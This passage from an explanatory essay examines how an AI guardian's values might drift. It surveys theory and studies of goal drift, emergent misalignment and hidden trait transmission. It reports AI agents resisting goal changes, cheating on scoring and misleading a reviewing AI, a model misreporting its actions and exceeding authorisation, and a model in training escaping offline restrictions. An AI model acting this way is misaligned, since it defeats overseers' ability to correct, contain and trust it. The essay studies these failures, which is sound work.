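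If thousands of copies of the guardian all ran the same software, a fault that stopped one might stop them all. Several guardians with different designs would be less likely to fail together, but the builders would have to align every one of them. An attacker might also change the guardian's goals instead of switching it off, which would be worse.

The harm from a breakdown would depend on what people had given up because they trusted the guardian. If they had closed their disease laboratories and forgotten how to run the power grid, a month without the guardian could be more dangerous than never having had one. If they had kept the laboratories and the skills, they would be roughly back where they started, though perhaps with more dangerous technology around.

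A working guardian could also make an honest mistake. If it gave everyone the same vaccine, a hidden defect would harm everyone, whereas a defect in one of ten vaccines developed by ten countries would harm only some people. The guardian could reduce this risk by vaccinating a small group first and waiting, but it might not have time during a fast-moving plague.

The guardian's inventions might be dangerous even if its actions weren't. Bernard warns that aligned AI could increase existential risk by speeding up bioengineering or arms races. Stone and colleagues also asked their physicists about a more exotic danger, whether arbitrarily advanced technology could trigger vacuum decay if such decay is possible at all. Eleven of the 20 gave a probability of zero, some because the extreme heat of the early universe would already have triggered it. Five gave 90% or more, on the grounds that sufficiently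 advanced technology can do anything the laws of physics allow. One device that respondents suggested was a particle accelerator as big as the Sun. People won't build one soon without a superintelligence, so the guardian would be partly responsible for this danger unless it made sure that nobody built one.

Plagues that the guardian could stop only by doing something terrible don't make having a guardian worse than having none. Neither do the cosmic disasters in the survival model, or most dangers that nobody has thought of. This no longer holds if people neglect their own precautions because they expect the guardian to save them.

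The guardian's mistakes, inventions and breakdowns add a separate hazard, c. The guardian improves humanity's chances only when c + d is less than h − u. On the earlier figures, h − u was 0.09% a year. If c were 0.05%, the hazard from drift, d, would have to stay below 0.04%, or less than one catastrophic failure every 2,500 years on average. Builders can't reduce the part of u that comes from exploding stars, but they have a good deal of control over c. They can use more than one design, test new technology in stages and pay people to keep the old disease laboratories open.

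## How could an aligned guardian's values drift?

A surgeon who wants to save lives would refuse a pill that made her stop caring about her patients, because she can see that more of them would die. An aligned guardian would have the same reason to refuse a change to its goals. The AI researcher Steve Omohundro made this argument in 2008, and Bostrom used similar reasoning in 2003 to claim that a friendly superintelligence would stay friendly. If the argument always worked, the drift hazard d in the survival model would be close to zero.

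### Which agents want to change their goals?

In *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016) worked out when the argument holds. They represent an agent's goals by a utility function that scores each situation from 0 to 1, and suppose the agent can rewrite this function at any time. The agent adds up the scores it expects in future, multiplying each by a discount factor γ for every step of delay. The highest possible total is 1/(1 − γ), which is 100 if γ is 0.99.

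In their example, an AI plays chess through a text interface and scores points by winning. It finds a bug that lets it type a command instead of a move. The command would replace its utility function with one that always returns 1. Whether the AI uses the command depends on how it evaluates the future. The figures below are invented. They assume that the AI gets an average utility of 0.6 per step by playing properly, and that after the change it would play carelessly and average 0.05 by its original utility function.

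| Type of agent | Which goals score the future? | Who does it expect to choose its later moves? | Value of playing on | Value of rewriting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | The goals it will have by then | Makes no difference | 60 | 100 |
| Ignorant | Its present goals | Its present self | 60 | 60 |
| Realistic | Its present goals | Its future self, with the new goals | 60 | 5 |

The hedonistic agent rewrites its goals. The ignorant agent doesn't realise that a rewrite would affect its later actions, so it is indifferent and might change its goals by accident. The realistic agent refuses to rewrite its goals. Everitt and colleagues prove that if it starts out choosing optimally, it will modify itself only in ways that leave its later choices just as good by its original goals.

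The proof covers only the goals, so the AI might still tamper with the chess program to make it report wins. A guardian could likewise keep its goal of protecting people and falsify its count of survivors. The proof also assumes that the agent knows what each modification will do and always picks the best action.

No real guardian would be perfect. Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020), in *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, looked at four kinds of imperfection. If the agent starts with slightly wrong values, has an inaccurate picture of the world or discounts the future wrongly, the resulting misalignment doesn't grow over time. But if it sometimes fails to choose the best action, its misalignment may grow exponentially. For example, a careless change to itself might make the agent more careless about the next one. If the chance of a serious mistake started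 at 0.001% and doubled with every rewrite, it would pass 1% after ten rewrites.

### Could a guardian rewrite itself into doing nothing?

Menezes (2016), in *Non-Evolutionary Superintelligences Do Nothing, Eventually*, predicts that any superintelligence designed by humans will eventually rewrite its own utility function and then do nothing. His example is an AI that solves a puzzle by sliding numbered tiles around a 3 × 3 grid until they are in order. Each solution scores 100 minus the number of moves. If the AI can rewrite its utility function, it can give itself an infinite score without moving a tile, and then it has no reason to do anything else. Menezes argues that locking the utility function would not prevent this, because a superintelligence could by definition get past any lock humans can design.

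Menezes may be right about locks, but an AI that can get past one still needs a reason to do so. The score is infinite only under the new utility function. Under the old one it is −1, because the AI has wasted a step and the tiles are still out of order. A realistic agent would therefore solve the puzzle. His prediction applies only to an AI that values the score itself rather than the ordered tiles.

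Engineers could mistakenly build a guardian that has an incentive to replace its goals with ones it can meet perfectly. Everitt and colleagues warn that an agent has this incentive if it maximises its score at each step by whatever goals it holds at that step. They associate this design with reinforcement learning, in which AI systems learn from rewards. A guardian that changed its goals in this way might stop working, but they also describe a worse outcome, in which the agent cares only about surviving to keep getting a perfect score and is hard to switch off.

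### Damage to the stored goals

A guardian that never wanted to change its goals could still lose them through a hardware fault. Suppose it keeps three copies of its goals, each with a 0.1% chance of damage in any year. At the end of the year it compares them and replaces any copy that disagrees with the other two. It loses the record only if at least two copies fail in the same year, and the probability of that is

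3 × 0.001² × 0.999 + 0.001³ ≈ 0.000003,

or about 0.0003%. With five copies it would be about 0.000001%.

With yearly repairs, the chance of losing the record over 1,000 years is about 0.3%. If the guardian never repaired its three copies in that time, there would be a 69% chance of damage to at least two of them, which is worse than keeping only one copy, with a 63% chance of damage.

Forethought points out that existing error-correcting codes need much less storage than whole copies. A similar method protects calculations. The guardian breaks a long calculation into parts, runs each part on several machines and passes on the most common answer. The number of machines for each part has to grow only with the logarithm of the calculation's length, so going from a million operations to a trillion about doubles it.

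As with the refuges, these methods work only if failures are independent, so the copies need to be far apart. With that precaution, Forethought considers the case for preserving information solid, and random damage is probably the smallest of a guardian's problems.

Deliberate damage is harder to prevent, because a single flaw in shared software could let an attacker change every copy. An attacker could also act through the engineers authorized to repair the copies, because the guardian will accept their changes. If the guardian refused their changes, it would also block attempts to correct real mistakes.

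### Passing goals to a successor

A copy is easy to check because it should be identical to the original. A redesigned guardian is supposed to be different, so somebody has to judge whether the differences affect its values. If each redesign has a 99.9% chance of preserving the values, and failures are independent, the values have about a 37% chance of surviving 1,000 redesigns (0.999^1,000). Raising that chance to 99% would require a failure rate of about one in 100,000 per redesign.

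The drift hazard therefore depends heavily on how often the guardian is redesigned. With one redesign a year, the hazard would be about 0.1% a year if every failure led to catastrophe. That is just above the 0.09% at which the guardian in the survival model stops being worth having. With one redesign a decade, it would be 0.01%, the figure for the better guardian. Voting among copies doesn't help if every copy adopts the same new design.

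*Embedded Agency* (2019) compares the problem to royal succession. A king who wants his heir to carry on his work may not be able to write down exactly what he wants. The heir will also face situations the king never imagined, so strict instructions would be no use. The problem is harder for an AI because its successor is meant to be cleverer than it is. An AI that never builds a successor faces a similar problem, since it can become much cleverer than its past self by learning for long enough.

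The obvious precaution is to test each new design before adopting it. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (Moser, Frolov et al., 2026) proves that no automatic test can accept every genuine improvement and reject everything else. For any such test, a programmer can write a candidate that runs the test on itself, then does badly if accepted and well if rejected. The result is closely related to the halting problem and has similar limits. A test can still block every bad change, for instance by rejecting all changes, and the theorem doesn't apply to tests that involve human judgement.

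Moser and colleagues also show how ordinary tests can mislead without any trickery. Suppose a guardian can perform 20 duties, but so slowly that it finishes none of them before a timed test ends, and it scores zero. Each redesign makes it fast enough to pass on one duty but unable to perform another. After ten redesigns, its score has risen to 10, but it can perform only 10 duties. An occasional longer test would reveal the loss, but some of a guardian's duties might take a century to test.

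A redesign can also change how the guardian chooses later redesigns. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (2026) points out that someone must then recheck whether the old guarantees still hold.

### Could a guardian prove that its successor is trustworthy?

A mathematical proof would be better than any test. In 2013, Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff studied agents that build similar or better versions of themselves, which then do the same. LessWrong's *tiling agents* describes this as an agent tiling itself, like a pattern repeating across a floor. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff ran into an obstacle that comes from a theorem Martin Löb published in 1955.

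Suppose a guardian acts only when it has proved that an action is safe, and it plans to hand over to a cleverer successor that will follow the same rule. It can't check all the successor's actions in advance, because then it would gain little from the successor's extra intelligence. So it tries to prove in general that any action the successor proves safe really is safe.

If the guardian and its successor use the same axioms, the guardian is in effect trying to prove that its own proofs are reliable. By Löb's theorem, if a consistent proof system that can handle basic arithmetic can prove "if this system proves X, then X is true", it can also prove X. As *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (2022) explains, a system can therefore prove that its proof of a statement would be reliable only when it can already prove the statement itself.

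A guardian that trusted all its own proofs would have to accept "if I can prove that 0 = 1, then 0 = 1". By Löb's theorem, it could then prove that 0 = 1, and from that it could prove that any action was safe.

The guardian could give its successor weaker axioms, because a stronger system can prove that a weaker one is reliable. But the successor would have to do the same, so each generation could prove less than the one before. *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) mentions two constructions in which every agent in an endless chain can justify switching on the next, and none falls below a set level of deductive power. It also suggests letting the second agent prove theorems but not act. For a guardian that modifies itself, this could mean putting some parts of its code off limits.

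Trusting the successor without a good reason causes a different problem, the procrastination paradox. Suppose the guardian must vaccinate everyone, and any day will do. Each day's version trusts the next day's to do it, so nobody ever gets vaccinated. *Embedded Agency* notes that the existing ways to avoid both problems work only for limited kinds of agent, such as those that aim for a good enough result instead of the best one.

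Researchers have looked for other ways to avoid this problem. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) shows that several standard logics of knowledge and belief become inconsistent when an agent uses them to reason about itself, and proposes two that don't. A guardian could also trust its future self without proof, as people do. *Formalizing the presumption of independence* suggests that a system could plausibly trust itself without being blocked by Löb's theorem if it estimated how likely things are instead of proving them.

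So the obstacle doesn't mean a guardian will drift. But a guardian that relies on strong evidence instead of proof could be wrong about any successor, and even a 0.1% chance of error per successor is too high over 1,000 successors.

### When old concepts stop making sense

A guardian could keep its goals word for word and then discover that the words no longer refer to anything clear. In *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, de Blanc (2011) calls this an ontological crisis, where an ontology is an agent's model of what exists. His example is an AI that has to keep a room at a certain temperature and understands temperature as the movement of atoms. If it learns quantum physics, in which atoms aren't fundamental or clearly defined objects, it has to work out what its goal now means.

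Humans have had such crises too. Once ventilators could keep a heart beating after the brain had stopped working, doctors and lawmakers had to decide what counted as death. A guardian might face a similar question about the word "person". If it decided that a computer simulation of somebody's brain was the same person, it might see no harm in letting the body die.

De Blanc proposes a way to translate goals from an old model to a new one. The AI matches up the two models so that their predictions agree as closely as possible. He tried this on an AI that believes it is in a four-square corridor and wants to stand at the right-hand end. It can see only whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. It then learns that the corridor has five squares. The translation matches the old right-hand end with the new one, so the goal survives. The new middle square matches each of the two old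 middle squares with a probability of about one half.

De Blanc's translation could go wrong if the AI's goal had instead been to stand on the third square from the left. In the four-square corridor, that square is also second from the right. In the five-square corridor, these are different squares, and the translation gives full value to the second from the right and only about half to the third from the left. The programmers might have meant either, and the AI could not work out which from its old model.

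De Blanc calls his method ad hoc. It works only for simple models with a fixed list of possible states, and would take too much computation for large models. *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) notes that the things described in an AI's goal may match nothing in the model it learns. The goal then can't be translated, and the AI either fails or keeps searching.

### Learning from experience

A guardian has to keep learning, because new weapons and diseases will keep appearing. Forethought warns that error correction protects only against faulty processing, so it doesn't help if the AI's goals change as a result of processing information correctly. People's values change partly because of hunger, ageing and pressure to fit in, which a machine needn't have. But they also change when people hear an argument or live through something, and the same could happen to an AI whose goals, like ours,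 are mixed up with its habits and intuitions.

A guardian that spent 50 years catching terrorists might gradually come to treat any wish for privacy as a sign of guilt. Each lesson it learned along the way might have been reasonable, and no engineer could point to a moment when a fault occurred.

Designers could try to separate a guardian's goals from everything else and build in a procedure for updating them. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) notes that such updates may conflict with the goals the AI already has. Everitt and colleagues similarly conclude that if learning would change their realistic agent's utility function, the agent will have an incentive to turn itself into one that doesn't learn. The reasoning that protects a guardian from drift could therefore also stop it from learning what people want.

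One way to avoid this is to fix the guardian's goal as "give people what they value" and let it learn only what they value. But *Embedded Agency* points out that changing people might be easier for an AI with this goal than satisfying them. For example, if a drug made people want only more of it, the guardian could very easily achieve its goal by giving the drug to everyone.

### Preserving the meaning of a goal

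Forethought proposes storing the goal in a mind instead of a document. We can't ask the people who wrote the Bible about technology they never imagined, but a stored mind could answer such questions. It might be a detailed computer copy of a human brain, or an AI that had spent a long time discussing difficult cases with the founders.

When a hard question came up, the guardian would start a fresh copy of this reference mind, explain the situation and ask for a decision. The copy would have had no time to drift. There is still a risk that the explanation would sway it, so the guardian could brief several copies in different ways and have them discuss the answer. Forethought lists three signs that a better-informed mind may have drifted:

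- Its wishes plainly contradict a clear statement of the original values.
- A less-informed version hears a fair summary of its reasoning and is confident that it has broken a rule it was never meant to break.
- Its answer depends on something irrelevant, such as the order in which it heard the arguments.

None of these is conclusive. A short summary can make a good decision sound terrible, for instance by mentioning that a doctor cut somebody open but not that the patient had appendicitis. Forethought therefore says the less-informed version should need a lot of convincing before it overrules the better-informed one.

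The guardian would also need to check that the AIs doing its everyday work remained loyal. It could often reset them to a well-tested state, and have copies that had seen less of a problem approve the work of those that had studied it closely. It could also test them in simulated emergencies that they couldn't distinguish from real ones. But some situations are impossible to fake. A disloyal AI could wait to act until somebody showed it the factors of a huge number that no tester could factorise. To catch such an AI, the testers would have to read its internal workings directly. Forethought thinks it more likely than not that people could eventually build AIs that made this possible.

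Forethought concludes that an institution could probably eliminate almost all internal drift if it wanted to. Forethought is less sure of this than of its argument about storage, and admits that it can't identify and rule out every possible source of drift. It is also considering roughly human-level AI, and its tests work best when the testers are at least as capable as the AI they are testing. Copies of a superintelligent guardian could test it, but humans and earlier versions would be at a disadvantage. Forethought suggests making each new version only slightly more capable than the last and having several testers check every decision.

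These safeguards protect the record of a goal much better than its interpretation. The text of the US Constitution's ban on "cruel and unusual punishments" has survived since 1791, but judges still disagree about what it forbids. If three copies of a reference mind each had an independent 10% chance of misreading a goal, a majority would misread it only 2.8% of the time. But if all three always made the same mistakes, the figure would still be 10%, and the vote would be unanimous. Today's AI may have a similar problem. *When LLMs Modify Themselves* (2026) reports that language models kept the words for their values through many self-modifications, but this doesn't guarantee that they still acted on those values.

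A very cautious guardian could avoid hard questions of interpretation. Forethought describes an institution that bans philosophical arguments which might change its values, or stops all technological and social change so that no new dilemmas come up. That might well prevent drift, but people would have to live in a world that wasn't allowed to change.

### Drift and moral learning

Some changes in a guardian's values would be welcome. In 1800, Britain hanged people for theft and for homosexual acts. A guardian that shared the views of most British people at the time would presumably have upheld both laws. If its values had not drifted since, it would be badly unaligned today.

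| The guardian's goals | What people value | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Stay the same | Stays the same | The guardian stays aligned |
| Change | Stays the same | Usually value drift |
| Stay the same | Changes | The guardian becomes unaligned without drifting |
| Change | Changes | Moral learning if people changed their minds freely, manipulation if the guardian changed them to suit itself |

The table includes the word "usually" because a guardian might work something out before people do. If it had decided in 1800 that hanging thieves was wrong, most British people would have thought it was malfunctioning. One way to tell insight from malfunction is to have the guardian explain its reasons and see whether people come to agree. But a superintelligence could probably persuade people of almost anything, so their agreement would be much weaker evidence if it had persuaded them. It would be safer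 for the guardian to leave the laws alone until people had debated the matter among themselves, although innocent people would suffer in the meantime.

Forethought thinks it could be good for an institution to resist every source of change except a few that people endorse, such as democratic votes or moral reflection. A guardian built that way could still find that its goals conflict. Suppose it wants to stay in power, obey people and leave their opinions alone, and then a new technology leads most people to want to replace it. It would have to give up power, disobey them or try to change their opinions. Only giving up power would keep it aligned, but that would leave humanity without a guardian.

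## What do tests of present AI systems show about drift?

To show that an AI system has drifted, researchers need to see it pursue its goal and later depart from it when it could have carried on. For example, a night watchman who patrols faithfully for a month and then starts sleeping on duty has drifted. One who sleeps from the first night never meant to do the job, and one who misreads the map and guards the wrong building has made a mistake.

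Even then, the departure may be reasonable. According to *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026), testers still have no standard way to tell drift from acceptable adaptation. A military agent that changes its priorities may be responding to new intelligence as its commander wants, or it may have gradually come to misread the commander's intentions.

### Can people talk an agent out of its goal?

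Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, put each of four language models in charge of a simulated investment fund. The standing instructions gave each agent one goal, either to maximise profits or to minimise the carbon emissions of the companies it invested in. Over 30 simulated quarters, the agent received news stories and emails from unhappy investors and staff that favoured the other goal, though none ordered it to switch. If it gave in, it received good news about the fund's new strategy.

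The drift score is the share of the budget that an agent invests in line with its goal without pressure, minus the share it invests that way under pressure. An agent that goes from 80% to 60% scores 0.2. Arike and colleagues ran each test 20 times with different random events. When the instructions only stated the goal, average scores ranged from 0.25 to 0.37 for agents told to cut emissions and from 0.51 to 0.93 for agents told to make profits. Adding a reminder to pursue only the assigned goal nearly eliminated the drift. Some of these agents may therefore have treated listening to investors as part of the job.

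A harder test required the agent to make money first and return to cutting emissions once the fund reached a certain size. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after 16 quarters of making money. Claude 3.5 Sonnet sometimes failed to sell a few of its old stocks, but its new investments showed no drift in any of 240 runs. If those runs were independent, the true rate of drift in its new investments could still be as high as about 1.2% per run, at 95% confidence.

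The researchers suspected that agents were copying the pattern of their own earlier behaviour. When they replaced an agent's past messages with random text, the models that had drifted most in the original test tended to do badly again. Replacing the whole first phase with equally long filler had much less effect. But most of the correlations weren't statistically significant, so the copying explanation is tentative.

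*Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) repeated the pressure test on newer models, with ten runs for each. It also had the newer models take over a fund from GPT-4o mini after it had drifted, and showed them its full record. In the table, "thinking" models reason at length before acting.

| Model | Under pressure from the start | After taking over from the drifting agent |
|---|---|---|
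| Qwen3-235B, Gemini 2.5 Flash | Almost no drift | Usually drifted further |
| Thinking versions of Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Almost no drift | Usually recognised the goal but didn't fully return to it |
| GPT-5 mini, GPT-5.1 | Almost no drift | Returned to the goal |

The models that went wrong after taking over from another agent had inherited that agent's drift. They hadn't drifted themselves in the strict sense, because they had never pursued the goal in that run. A guardian's successor could inherit drift in the same way if it learned the job from its predecessor's records.

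Some of the failures look more like misunderstandings than drift. GPT-5 mini returned fully to its goal only when the instructions stated that the budget included stocks the fund already owned. Most models also recovered well in a simulated emergency room, where they had to see insured patients before uninsured ones but were pressured to treat the sickest first. An agent that "drifted" in that test would have been behaving better by most people's standards.

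Menon and colleagues also rewrote an agent's instructions partway through a run to change its goal from profits to emissions. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently failed to adopt the new goal. A guardian that behaved like this would resist drift, but its overseers couldn't correct it.

Agents also give up some instructions more readily than others. In *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict*, Saebo, Gibson and colleagues (2026) gave coding agents 12 tasks and a rule that favoured one value over another, such as speed over security. Comments in the code argued for breaking the rule. GPT-5 mini followed the speed rule at first, but by the ninth task it was breaking the rule in all ten runs. With so few runs, the true rate at that stage could be as low as about 70%. The model drifted little when the rule favoured security and the comments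 favoured speed.

During those 12 tasks, GPT-5 mini seems to have reverted to a value it had learned in training instead of following its instructions. It probably hadn't acquired a new value. This reversion might reassure people who trust the model's training, but an attacker could exploit it by planting a false security warning. Grok Code Fast 1 also stopped following a rule that protected users' privacy when the comments were in favor of more useful data.

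Some of the other results may only show that the agents were bad at following the instruction. In a few tests without any pressure, agents broke the rules more often as they went on, but a second check for deliberate violations found none.

### How easily does further training change a model's values?

The experiments above changed only the text given to the models. Fine-tuning changes the model itself, by training a finished model further on a smaller set of examples. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on computer code with security flaws. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) describes how the model then gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming, for example suggesting violence as a way to make quick money. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. It fits the definition of drift because the model behaved well beforehand,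 but the cause was training imposed from outside.

How often misalignment appears depends on which questions researchers ask and which model they use. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) point out that the original misalignment rate was 20% on eight questions picked afterwards for their interesting results, but 6% on 48 questions chosen in advance. They reproduced the effect in GPT-4o, but only two of 12 open-weight models became misaligned both times they were trained.

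Those two were among the largest, and larger models were more susceptible overall. That is a bad sign for a guardian, which might be larger still, but results from 13 models are weak evidence about a superintelligence.

Schreiber and Goldstein also found that the models learned to write insecure code before they became broadly misaligned. In five of the seven cases of misalignment, engineers could have avoided it by stopping training early, when the model had learned at least 90% of the skill. In the other two cases, stopping in time would have left the model with 75% or 87% of the skill.

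Researchers have tried to reverse the damage as well as avoid it. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) found that a small amount of training on harmless examples could make a misaligned model behave well again, even if the examples had nothing to do with alignment. Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, tested how robust such recoveries are by training one model on bad financial advice, then good advice, then bad advice again. Forty examples of good advice seemed to realign the model, which then resisted the second round of bad advice. But the good answers were much longer than the bad ones. When the researchers made the lengths similar, most of the rapid recovery disappeared and they could misalign the model again.

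Fixing misalignment can also hide it. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) describes results in which three methods that developers use in practice reduced misalignment, but certain prompts, including harmless ones, still triggered it. In another of these results, stopping the training early removed the misalignment from one model but only suppressed it in another. Engineers who checked a repaired guardian with ordinary questions might miss the same kind of fault.

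Starting with a better-behaved model doesn't seem to help. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) made some models less prone to misalignment by changing the text they first learned from. But all four of the paper's models became misaligned after fine-tuning on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or advice about extreme sports.

However, *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) shows that further training can weaken one preference but leave another largely intact. Researchers gave models a preference for cheese and one for America, then trained them further without rewarding them for abandoning either. The models still preferred cheese at least 90% of the time, but in some cases they preferred America less than 20% of the time. The rate of severe emergent misalignment never rose above 0.5%, even after training that rewarded cheating. Similarly, a redesigned guardian might still care about human life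 but no longer respect privacy, so engineers would have to check each value separately.

Drift can also pass from one model to another through data that looks harmless. In *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, researchers had a misaligned model produce lists of numbers and removed any with sinister associations, such as 666. Training another model on the rest made it misaligned too. If a drifted guardian helped to train its successor, people might find nothing wrong with the training data.

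### Have deployed or nearly deployed systems drifted?

OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026 but shelved it after internal tests. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor. It sometimes misreported its actions, and it tended to exceed what users had authorised without checking with them. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* adds that the model was less "lazy" about difficult tasks, and that OpenAI had to weigh this persistence against the risk of unauthorised behaviour.

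The model's behavior looks more like drift between versions than drift within a single system. Its faults probably came from training, and neither account describes it keeping within its limits at first and straying later. A change that made the model more persistent may also have made it less restrained. A guardian's redesigns could go wrong in the same way. Here, the developer noticed the faults before releasing the model.

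On 20 September, a different OpenAI model that was still in training got around the restrictions that were supposed to keep it offline and contacted a public chatbot. Monitoring software alerted the company after 15 minutes, and OpenAI stopped the run about two and a half hours later. It then paused training and other work with its most capable models. Mint's account doesn't show that the model had ever adopted staying offline as a goal. The model may have just treated the restriction as an obstacle to its task, which would be a fault it already had rather than drift.

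The UK government's AI Security Institute found that GPT-6 Astra was more likely than two earlier OpenAI models to carry out unauthorised attacks in simulations. This too compares different models rather than one model over time.

In early September, OpenAI gave GPT-6 Astra its "critical" risk rating for cybersecurity, meaning that with the right tools and access the model could find new weaknesses in secure systems and attack them without human help. The rating measures ability, so it doesn't show whether the model's goals are stable. OpenAI itself reported both this rating and the internal tests of GPT-6.1 Astra. Since a company has commercial reasons to play down its products' faults, these unfavourable reports are probably more reliable than favourable ones would be.

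### Can developers repair misaligned systems?

The best evidence that AI agents can correct bad behaviour in other models comes from *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026). The researchers had agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 look for ways to train small language models out of ten kinds of bad behaviour, including deception, power seeking and sycophancy (agreeing with users even when they are wrong). The agents read earlier research, proposed a method, trained a model with it for about 30 minutes, checked the score and tried again, for up to 48 hours.

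The best methods reduced all ten failures, including on tests the agents hadn't known about, and still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. They also beat the best ideas from 28 experienced human researchers on all seven failures the humans worked on. That comparison gave the agents an advantage, because the humans couldn't revise their ideas after seeing results, while the agents' score was the best of roughly 150 attempts.

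Chen and colleagues then ran a test closer to the problem of overseeing a guardian. They had Claude Sonnet 5 create training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model (the two scored 156 and 158 on the capability index the researchers used). After about 60 hours, the early version scored 65% on an alignment audit, compared with 72% for the version that Anthropic released after its full alignment training. So a weaker AI can help align a stronger one, at least when the gap is small, but the gap between people and a superintelligent guardian would be enormous.

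The agents cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. In most of these, they resubmitted the same model in the hope of a lucky score, but in eight they tried to mislead the AI that reviewed their proposals. None of the cheating affected the methods that the study reported. Chen and colleagues warn that their agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection, and that a more determined agent might tamper with the scoring.

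In *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* (2026), researchers replaced 5% of a model's training data with material focused on alignment. The model became more aligned and did at least as well as a comparison model in science, mathematics and coding. Developers may therefore be able to improve a model's alignment without making it less capable.

These results are encouraging, but some are self-reported. In the study with Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic's researchers measured how well one Anthropic model had trained another. Chen and colleagues also didn't test whether the improvements would survive extensive further training on other tasks, which is what we would most want to know about drift. Their method works only on failures that somebody has already identified and can measure. If a guardian's idea of a threat shifted slightly each year, the agents might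 have no test to improve on.

### From a few days to a few centuries

None of these systems is a superintelligence, and their runs last for hours or days. In the survival model, an aligned guardian was worth having only if its drift hazard stayed below 0.09% a year. To show with 95% confidence that a guardian meets this limit, engineers would need about 3,300 years of operation without a catastrophic failure. They could run 3,300 copies for one year instead, but the copies might all share the same flaw, and a one-year test can't reveal a fault that appears in the fiftieth year.

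The newer models did perform better, but this doesn't show that the improvement would continue up to superintelligence. Arike and colleagues advised against using their test to compare future models, because it was already too easy for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. When Menon and colleagues made the test harder, many of the newer models failed.

The fine-tuning experiments also don't refute the theoretical argument that a capable agent would protect its goals. GPT-4o had no way to refuse its training on insecure code, whereas a guardian might foresee the effects of such training and prevent it. Arike and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment by Ryan Greenblatt and others in which language models sometimes tried to stop changes to their values without being told to. But in every successful repair described here, people could stop the model, copy it and retrain it whether or not it cooperated.

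## What would protection cost in freedom, and would a limited guardian cost less?

Nurses and machines monitor patients in intensive care day and night, and the patients can't choose when to eat, sleep or go home. Most of us would accept that for a week to avoid dying, but not for the rest of our lives. Even a guardian whose values never drifted might impose similar monitoring and restrictions on everyone, so people could be safer under it and still be worse off.

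### Privacy and research

Suppose a guardian correctly suspects 99.9% of Bostrom's 8,000 would-be destroyers and wrongly suspects only 0.1% of everyone else. It would have about eight million innocent suspects, a thousand for every dangerous one. Checking their purchases more closely would do little harm, but locking them all up would be an enormous injustice. A guardian that wrongly suspected only one person in a million would have about 8,000 innocent suspects, but it might have to know far more about everybody to be that accurate.

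A guardian could be more discreet than a police force, because it could delete what it saw and no human would have to look at the recordings. People who mainly want privacy from their neighbours or their government might lose very little. Others would object to being watched at all, and nobody could be sure the recordings would stay private.

People would also lose the freedom to do some kinds of research. *Does Humanity Need an AI Nanny?* (Goertzel, 2011) proposes a guardian with a duty to prevent any technology that would threaten its ability to do its job. That would cover rival AIs and probably a good deal of biology, since the same experiments can lead to a vaccine or a weapon. Suppose a ban delays the cure for a disease that kills a million people a year by ten years. Ten million people, or 0.125% of the world's population, would die because of the delay. If we count only people alive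 today, the ban is worth having as long as it lowers the chance of everybody dying by more than 0.125 percentage points.

The guardian could reduce this loss of freedom by doing the dangerous research itself and giving people only the vaccine. But people would then depend on inventions that the guardian wouldn't let them understand.

### Losing the power to govern

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that people could lose control of their civilisation without any AI seizing it. They think economies and governments serve people fairly well today because people deliberately steer them, by voting, going on strike and choosing what to buy, and because these systems can't run without human work. The second reason is easy to overlook because it has always been true. In the United States, about 60% of GDP goes to paying for labour, and consumer spending makes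 up about 70%. You can buy a coffee because farmers, drivers and baristas earn a living by supplying it, and because you have a job that pays for it.

If AIs could do nearly all of this work better and more cheaply, firms that insisted on human workers and oversight would lose business to firms that didn't. People would earn less and so have less influence as customers. Governments funded by taxes on AI profits would have less reason to listen to voters. Companies could use their growing wealth to shape laws and public opinion, which would make the change harder to reverse. People would also stop training for jobs they expected to disappear.

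Kulveit and colleagues describe a milder outcome, in which people stay rich but decide less and less, and a more severe one, in which AI companies and systems outbid people for land and energy until they can't afford necessities. Aligning each AI with its designers' intentions wouldn't be enough to prevent this, and the researchers say nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping it.

They describe many competing AIs, and a guardian might help by limiting the competition. But it would weaken people's position in another way. Rulers have always needed soldiers, taxpayers and clerks, any of whom could refuse to cooperate. A guardian with enough robots would need none of them. It could still hold elections and respect the results, but only its goodwill would give people any influence. It might also fail to notice that people were losing influence if they handed over only a few more decisions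 each year.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, notes that they assume uninterrupted progress in AI while people gradually lose power. Voters who were losing their jobs might force a slowdown while they still could. A guardian that banned new AI would also interrupt that progress, but by then it would hold much of the power itself.

A guardian could also lock in its moral views, because it can't protect what people value without taking sides on some moral questions. It would have to decide, for example, whether parents may redesign their children's minds and whether animals deserve protection. Countries now answer such questions differently and can learn from each other's mistakes. If a guardian enforced one answer everywhere, people might never find out that another would have worked better.

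### Would an aligned guardian take these costs into account?

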